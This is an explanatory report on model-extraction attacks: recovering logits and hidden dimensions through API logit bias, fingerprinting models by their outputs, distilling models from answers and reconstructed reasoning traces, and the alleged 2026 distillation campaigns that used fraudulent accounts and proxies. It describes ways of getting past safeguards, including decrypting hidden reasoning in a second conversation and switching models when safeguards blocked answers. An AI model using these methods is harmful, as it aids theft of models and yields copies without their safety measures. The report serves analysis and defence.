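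After OpenAI's change, logit bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer affected the log probabilities that the interface returned. This stopped an attacker from reading off the logit of "zebra" with one query, but it also took a useful feature away from ordinary customers. Someone who uses a model to sort headlines may want to know the probabilities it assigns to "Arts" and "Sports", even if neither is among its most likely next words. Adding a bias of 100 to both used to make the interface report them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had relied on this trick asked for a way around the change. In a later thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another customer asked for the feature itself. In return, customers got up to 20 log probabilities instead of five, as one noted in *Does logit_bias remove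 tokens from top_logprobs?*.

The change made extraction more expensive but not impossible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) points out that an OpenAI customer could still find the smallest bias that made the model pick a given token and calculate the token's log probability from it.

Removing logit bias would have prevented the attack, but users would have lost a way to control the model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses. They also showed that a provider can disguise the model's width by appending extra dimensions of random noise to the hidden vector, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 dimensions wide.

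### Identifying a model from its logits

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) applied the rank argument, which they had discovered independently, to a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of token probabilities, and the drop in singular values came between 4,600 and 4,650. Designers usually choose a power of two, and faulty answers can only raise the apparent rank, so the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096. A model of that width would typically have about 7 billion active parameters. The figure OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues remains unpublished, so outsiders can't use it to check this guess.

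Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the method. Each model's logits lie in their own space, which works as a signature. In the example with four tokens, logits of 2, 1, 5, 1 must have come from another model, because 5 isn't the sum of 2 and 1. The signature can even distinguish saved versions of the same model. An output from one version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that version's space but not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it.

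A customer could use this to detect when a provider has replaced a model without announcing it. If the logits for a prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes too, the last layer has changed. The test could also expose a company that sells someone else's open model under its own name, although the company could evade it by retraining the model slightly.

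Anyone who extracts the space can make up logits that lie in it, which makes this signature less useful as evidence. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter test. Nearly all language models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the possible logits form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. If that length is 1 in the example, the answer 1, 0, 1, 1 is possible but 2, 0, 2, 2 is not, even though both have the right sum and difference. A forger apparently has to work out this ellipse first, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of the width. In the paper, the calculation succeeded for a model with a width of 64, but at a width of 4,096 it would take about 69 billion times as long.

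Both signatures require numerical probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) showed that the order of the tokens can be enough. With seven tokens and a width of three, for example, a random W allowed only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. A complete ranking also reveals an approximate copy of the last layer. A provider can prevent this by returning only the top of the list, but the list has to be quite long to identify a model. In one test, distinguishing the open model Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version required the top 2,481 tokens.

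### Interfaces in 2026

Few commercial interfaces still offer what the 2024 attack needed. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most providers now return at most the log probability of the token the model picked and no longer accept logit bias. That setting allowed OpenAI's customers to find the log probability of any token, according to the 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues. OpenAI's help pages still described logit bias in July 2026, but didn't specify which models accept it.

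Where logit bias is still available, even an interface that returns only text can leak the last layer. It can leak slightly more than the 2024 attack recovered. That attack could find only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover the missing number from rounding errors. The gaps between the numbers a computer can store double in size at each power of two. Suppose that two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and very slightly more than 4 to the second. The gaps above 32 are wide enough that both sums round to 32, so the tokens tie and the first can win. If the logits are instead 29.875 and 27.875, the probabilities are the same, but the sums fall just below 32, where the gaps are half as wide. The excess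 over 4 now rounds up, and the second token wins.

This takes at most 52 queries for a pair of logits, under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits. Chen and Gong used it to extract the last layer of a model with 260,000 parameters, again up to an unknown G, using about 14,300 token choices for each of 96 or more prompts. They ran the model on their own server and didn't attack a commercial service. They also found that subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias is a simple defence.

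Ellis and colleagues assume an interface that offers no logit bias and returns only the log probability of the token the model picks. They send strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and Arabic letters, which make the next token very unpredictable. They repeat each prompt up to a million times, until many of the same tokens have appeared under thousands of different prompts. The log probabilities of these shared tokens form a complete table, and its rank gives an estimate of the model's width.

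An attacker can estimate the model's depth, or number of layers, by measuring how long it takes to respond. For very long prompts, this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. The attacker calibrates this relationship on open models, inserts the estimated width and solves for the number of layers. The attacker can then use the width and depth to estimate the total number of parameters.

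On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 50%, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model and cost between 12 and 190 times as much as the 2024 method would have with logit bias. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, an attacker would pay about $400,000 for a rough estimate of the model's size, without obtaining any of its weights.

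## How much ability passes to a model trained on another's answers?

On a narrow task, a student model can come within a few percentage points of a much larger teacher when trained only on the teacher's text. The gap is wider on hard, general problems. In one 2026 experiment, a teacher scored 87% on a set of difficult exam questions, and a student trained on its full reasoning scored 44%. Commercial providers usually hide that reasoning, but attackers can write a substitute from the answers and summaries they receive. In some tests, small students learned about as much from the substitute as from the original reasoning.

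### From queries to a copy

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that a developer who distils another's model can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. The developer may discard answers that fail a check, and then trains a student model to give each token of the remaining answers a higher probability. The student is usually an open model that already handles language well.

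Finally, the attacker tests the student on new questions. Fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, is easy to measure when the outputs are labels such as "cat". Two long texts rarely match word for word, even if both are right, so studies of language models mostly report accuracy. A very accurate student may still make quite different mistakes from its teacher.

An attacker learns more per query from probabilities than from labels because probabilities cover all the options at once. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attacker who sees the probabilities learns all three from one query. An attacker who sees only the chosen word has to repeat the query and count how often each word appears, and after 100 repeats the estimate of the 0.3 will still typically be off by about 0.05. *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality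 Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that training on probabilities brings the student closer to the teacher for every word in the vocabulary, while training on text only raises the probability of the word that appeared.

### What attackers collect

Customers of a language model usually get only text, but they can ask for several kinds. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes five methods.

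| Material | How the attacker gets it |
|---|---|
| Answers | Sends selected prompts and keeps the responses as training data |
| Reasoning traces | Asks the model to write out its steps on hard problems |
| Critiques | Submits a chain of reasoning and asks the model to improve it |
| Grading | Asks the model to score answers and explain its criteria |
| Comparisons | Trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student to fool it |

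Grading is valuable because chatbots learn partly from judgements about which of two answers is better. An attacker can use the teacher's judgements to rank the student's own attempts. All five methods also have innocent uses, since many customers want worked solutions or need one model to grade another's output.

### Early copies

*Knockoff Nets* (2019), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, showed that the queries don't have to resemble the teacher's training data. The researchers sent image classifiers random photographs from other collections and trained students on the answers. The students performed well even when their architecture differed from the teacher's, and a reasonable copy of one commercial image-recognition service cost as little as $30.

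Krishna and colleagues (2020) copied models built on BERT, a Google language model that companies adapted to tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They trained their copies on the originals' answers to queries, many of which were random sequences of words. For a few hundred dollars, they obtained copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals. They started with a public model already trained on English text, so it only had to learn the task from the answers.

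Copying a chatbot involves many tasks rather than one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the copies to be about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities, the copies had hardly improved, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Collecting more answers helped much less than starting from a stronger base model.

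These results date from when open models were weaker and the answers used for training were short, without reasoning traces. Later researchers improved both the training method and the training data.

### Fitting the attack to the target

Developers first train a chatbot to imitate example answers, and then train it on comparisons between better and worse ones. The usual extraction attack uses only imitation. Liang and colleagues designed an attack called LoRD that also uses comparisons, although the attacker has nobody to make them.

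In LoRD, the student writes two candidate answers to each query. The attacker checks which candidate becomes more probable as training moves the student towards the teacher's answer. Suppose candidate A's probability rises from 1% to 1.5% and candidate B's falls from 2% to 1.8%. LoRD treats A as the better answer and trains the student to raise A's probability relative to B's. A second, capped term in the loss function keeps the student close to the teacher's answer. If A is still too improbable, LoRD uses the teacher's answer instead.

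According to Liang and colleagues' theory, LoRD and plain imitation would produce the same student with unlimited data, but LoRD needs fewer queries. Plain imitation would ideally need every possible answer to each question, while LoRD's student explores by itself and needs a roughly constant number of answers. Both totals still grow exponentially with the length of the question, so neither is a realistic estimate of the queries needed. LoRD also did better in the experiments. Within a given domain, a student with 8 billion parameters turned data into text about as well as a commercial model that the researchers estimated to have 175 billion. It was up to three percentage points worse on translation and question answering, which require more knowledge.

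### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace gives the student the method as well as the result. If a problem asks for the number k that makes two vectors parallel, the answer "−1/3" alone teaches very little. The trace shows how to set up a proportion, solve it and check the solution, and the student can apply the same steps to other problems.

Very few reasoning traces can be enough to transfer ability to another model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The trained model beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics.

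The Chinese developer DeepSeek used far more traces from its own model, R1, in January 2025. It trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 worked solutions from R1, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026). Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov compared the smallest of these students with R1 in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). The student scored 81% on competition mathematics, compared with 92% for R1. It scored 33% on JEEBench, a set of exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, compared with 87% for R1, and 28% on coding problems, compared with 75%. R1 is about 450 times larger, so the student's size probably explains much of the gap.

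It is harder to tell how much of a student's improvement comes from the teacher. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, which suggests that they partly bring out abilities the base model already has. A powerful teacher may not be necessary. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that students learned more from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to teach than from the edited traces of models many times its size. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) found that a model trained on its own outputs scored the same in financial reasoning as one trained on those of a more advanced DeepSeek model.

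### Reconstructed reasoning

Because reasoning traces are such good training material, most commercial services return only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues showed how an attacker can fill in the missing reasoning with a method called Trace Inversion.

1. The attacker collects questions, traces and answers from an open helper model that shows its reasoning, and has another model summarise each trace.
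2. The attacker trains an inversion model to write the full trace when given the question, the summary and the answer.
3. The attacker queries the commercial model, passes its summaries and answers to the inversion model, and trains the student on the resulting traces together with the commercial model's answers.

A second version of the inversion model works without summaries. Both versions need training. An untrained model asked to reconstruct R1's reasoning wrote about 1,000 tokens, whereas R1's traces averaged about 6,100. After training on a weak helper's traces, the version with summaries wrote about 5,000 tokens and shared many more words with R1's traces.

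The researchers used 10,000 queries for each of two teachers, R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. R1 shows its reasoning, so they could compare the reconstructed traces with real ones. The weak helper was the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. The scores below, in percent, are for a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters.

| Training material | R1: mathematics | R1: JEEBench | GPT-5.4 mini: mathematics | GPT-5.4 mini: JEEBench |
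|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 71.8 | 36.3 | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as helper | 74.4 | 37.1 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| Teacher's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | hidden | hidden |
| Teacher's own score | 91.6 | 87.1 | 91.4 | 85.1 |

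Training on answers alone made the student worse, and adding GPT-5.4 mini's summaries made it much worse still. Training on reconstructed traces clearly worked better than either. It sometimes worked better than training on R1's real traces, perhaps because real traces include dead ends that the inversion model, which already has the answer, leaves out.

The evidence that the student acquired GPT-5.4 mini's ability is weaker. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the student scored 31.6% on JEEBench with the weak helper, compared with 19.7% when they trained it directly on that helper's traces. But it had scored 28.3% before any training, so the attack raised its score by only 3.3 points, and its score on coding problems fell by about as much. The gains were larger with R1 as the helper, but R1 is roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini. Training directly on R1's traces also gave 43.7% on JEEBench,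 without any queries to OpenAI.

With R1 as the helper, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the student's score in mathematics from 67.0% to 80.8%. Its JEEBench score rose from 38.8% to 44.5%, with most of that gain coming from the first 5,000 extra queries. Ten thousand queries cost $173.

Coding remained a weak point, probably because the reconstructed traces had a mathematical style and didn't fit the coding test's expected format. *TraceForge* (2026) tries to avoid such mismatches by training its trace generator on reasoning from the student's own model family. It aims for traces that are useful to the student without trying to match the teacher's hidden ones. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that an inversion model trained on a single helper may work poorly for teachers that reason differently.

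### Further training after distillation

All these experiments measure the student straight after distillation, but a serious attacker would probably continue with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model tries each problem many times, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

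Distillation and reinforcement learning work well in combination because distillation widens the range of solutions the student attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. The range widens because distillation heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to any output that has a high probability under the teacher. The student makes more mistakes as a result, but given many attempts, it solves more problems at least once. Even one success in 50 tries is enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reinforce, which it lacks when the model never solves the problem.

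This means the traces only need to give the student a good start. Javaheri and colleagues summarised the traces of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked a small Llama model, which they had not trained for the task, to expand the summaries. They then trained another small Llama model on the expanded traces, followed by reinforcement learning, and it improved about as much as a student trained on the original traces. The researchers also ran the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to rebuild approximate traces. They lacked the computing power to test both training steps together on students with more than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that a rival company would train.

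### OpenAI's study

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of the same question. OpenAI trained two identical copies of a pre-trained student model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on what a customer normally sees, namely final answers, reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools. The tasks were in coding and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report.

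After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, OKDIARIO reports, the student with exact traces did better only at the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this compute was the inference budget, meaning the computation a student may use to answer a question.

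OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. Javaheri and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their own experiments, but the findings are compatible. In both studies, most or all of the advantage of exact traces disappeared after reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's study, an advantage remained at the largest thinking budget. This could matter greatly, because an attacker with a difficult target would presumably let the copy think for as long as possible. However, the study may understate the value of visible output if OpenAI trained the second student on the summaries without first expanding them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning secret.

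### Do safeguards pass to the copy?

OpenAI warns that a copy can acquire a model's skills without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any" of the original's safety training, though its brief gives no experimental evidence for this.

Some safeguards can't pass to a copy because they are outside the model that the student imitates. For example, a provider may run separate classifiers to screen requests and answers. Other safeguards are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but this appears mainly when somebody makes such a request. An attacker who asks thousands of ordinary programming questions collects few refusals and can delete them. Harmful skills are harder to separate from harmless ones, because what a student learns from harmless code may also help it attack software.

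Yu and colleagues at CTGT, a company that develops models for finance, tested something close to this. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on 76 politically sensitive questions about China than on matched control questions. They trained students on its outputs to improve the students' financial reasoning. The students improved, but were no more censored than the American model they started from. Political censorship is only a stand-in for safety training, and the students had little chance to learn censorship from training on finance.

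Safety behaviour can pass to a copy if the training examples include it. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models produced less toxic text after training on ChatGPT's answers. Liang and colleagues included two alignment tasks in their tests of LoRD and regard such behaviour as something else an attacker could steal. If an attacker collects only code or mathematics, the copy's safety depends mainly on the base model and on what its new owner does with it. The Forum's claim is plausible in that case, but it isn't a general rule about distillation.

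### What the student still lacks

The teacher's answers contain little about subjects the attacker never asked about. They can also omit parts of the teacher's reasoning, and a plausible reconstruction won't necessarily restore them. If the reasoning included a rejected approach that neither the answer nor the summary mentions, the inversion model can only guess at it.

The attacker also needs a capable base model, since the examples build on what the model learned in pre-training. Open models meet this need for free, up to a point. Training a student with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples takes little computation, and Zhang and colleagues did it on eight processors of a type Nvidia introduced in 2020. After pre-training, reinforcement learning takes much more computation than any other part of training.

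## What is known about large copying campaigns against commercial models?

Between February and September 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused eight Chinese companies of collecting answers from American models on a very large scale to train their own models. In the largest reported campaign, the accused company exchanged more than 151 million prompts and answers with Anthropic's models within three months. The accusers agree on the methods and on several of the companies involved, but they have published very little of the data behind their claims. Nobody has measured how much the copied answers contributed to the accused companies' models.

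### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to TechInformed. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, using "new, obfuscated methods" and third-party services that hid where its requests came from. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code for accessing American models. A day later, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning traces. Google didn't say who was responsible.

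The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |
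| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers; synchronised traffic and shared payment methods |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for about 1%. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics.

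A single request from one of these campaigns may look innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### Resellers and account networks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. People there can buy access from proxy services, also called transfer stations. A proxy service holds accounts with the American provider, forwards its customers' requests through them and returns the answers. The requests seem to the provider to come from the account holders.

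Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that these services register thousands of accounts under false identities, with fake or stolen payment cards. They also use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software send queries at the company's expense. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them within teams. If the subscription has a flat fee, this saves money without theft, because each query costs less the more the team uses the account.

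Proxy services expect to lose accounts and replace them quickly. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Ordinary customers bring in money and make the distillation harder to notice.

Proxy services can also earn money by saving their customers' exchanges and selling them as training data. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from such vendors. It also says that MiniMax secretly runs its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its purpose is to collect those models' answers. The users of such a service supply realistic prompts and may also pay for the queries.

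Legitimate intermediaries also limit what a provider can see. CNAS points to routing services such as OpenRouter, which give app developers a single interface to many companies' models, and to cloud platforms that host the models. Amazon promises customers of its platform that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. If a company spreads its requests over several of these routes, each provider sees only a fraction of them.

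Shared networks make it harder to tell who is behind a request. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of people or companies involved, and using a proxy isn't in itself evidence of distillation.

### The disclosures of September 2026

In a joint advisory published on 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They concluded that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

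The agencies list which models each company targeted and for which skills. Alibaba, for instance, targeted software engineering and customer service dialogue, while StepFun targeted coding and agentic functions, which are tasks a model carries out by using tools over many steps. MiniMax also inserted instructions telling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

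| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the total in Anthropic's February disclosure. The periods differ in length, so the table understates DeepSeek's activity relative to Alibaba's. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day in July, compared with about 150,000 in its entire campaign in the February disclosure.

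Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Alibaba used the results to train several versions of its Qwen models. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded requests from some customers to Claude and showed them Claude's replies while they thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users who reached its models through programming tools such as Claude Code. Neither company seems to have told its customers. The forwarded requests included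 passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance records from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

Xiaomi, by contrast, answered its users with its own models. It saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Most of this activity began just as a free trial of a Xiaomi model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract programmers whose sessions it could use.

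Zhipu mainly used Claude to tidy up reasoning traces it had already collected. It also tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, which was Anthropic's strongest publicly available model at the time. When Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less useful, Zhipu switched to another American company's model and used an older Claude model as the grader.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller campaign to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models hide from customers. One method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model to decrypt it in another. The activity began at a low level on 1 July, rose to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped by 28 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.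 Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to the same group. It didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded.

### How strong is the evidence?

Almost all of this information comes from the accused companies' competitors or from the US government. Outsiders can't check the attributions because the providers keep the account records, network addresses and prompts private. In February, Anthropic did at least name the kinds of records it had used. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and cited security reasons for withholding further information. This may be a good reason, since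 a detailed explanation would help the next attacker avoid detection, but the claim remains unverified.

The accusers also benefit if people believe them. Anthropic had long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and used its February disclosure to argue for them. The government is competing with China over AI, and its findings may depend partly on what the companies told it. But the government is not simply Anthropic's ally. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes how President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

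OpenAI and Anthropic both say that Moonshot recovered hidden reasoning by moving it from one conversation to another. Independent researchers had already tested related attacks successfully on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models in early July. Their results make the method credible but don't show who used it.

The advisory's details are less reliable. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The twelve include Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in February, August and September 2025. None of these can have contributed to the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. That would explain the inclusion of Claude 3.7, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after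 the period the agencies give.

The agencies' account of Moonshot raises similar questions. They list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI published that model for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot did not need covert access to it. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's own report neither confirms this nor rules it out. Its account of Moonshot names only the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

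Most of the activity in the campaign OpenAI stopped probably came too late to help train Kimi K3, although Business Today suggests the campaign may have contributed. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the main burst of requests.

The best evidence from outside the dispute is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* on 17 November 2026. It shows that Chinese researchers distil American models quite openly. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in 2025. These projects are far smaller than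 the alleged campaigns. They show that distillation is common, but not that any company used thousands of false accounts.

### Denials and objections

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusations in April "slander", according to 4o4-ai, a news site summarising an Ars Technica report. Alibaba didn't respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about a June letter in which Anthropic first accused it.

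*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right about the industry, as Anthropic and the agencies concede. They object to false identities, evasion of bans and breach of contract, which Tian's argument doesn't address. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of distillers three months later.

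Critics also object that the companies alleging these campaigns built their own models from other people's work without asking. The New York Times sued OpenAI over this in 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This makes the companies less sympathetic, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

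### How much do the Chinese models owe to distillation?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples, and CNAS argues that even a third of Lambert's total would be far larger than that.

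The companies' shares were very unequal, so dividing the total by three is misleading. At Lambert's rate of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the set used for R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to more than 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges in July 2026 also come to more than 100 billion, if the same rate still applied.

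The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a student model learns, as the s1 experiment showed with only a thousand traces. Some of the exchanges in Anthropic's September totals weren't new training examples, because Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up text it already had.

Directly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base models nor the data. Comparisons of finished models are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but their developers may have either copied the skills that are easiest to extract or concentrated on the most profitable ones.

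CNAS nevertheless infers that distillation must be helping these companies, because otherwise they would be making a "remarkable strategic error". Their use of distillation shows at most that they expect some benefit. Even a modest improvement could justify the queries, which are cheap when sent through shared subscriptions or stolen keys.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but these experiments don't show how much any particular Chinese model gained.

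### The official response

In NSTM-4, a memorandum sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). A later State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

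The memorandum promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but was "underwhelmed" by the measures. Sharing information could still be useful, because a campaign spread over several providers is easier to recognise when the providers compare records.

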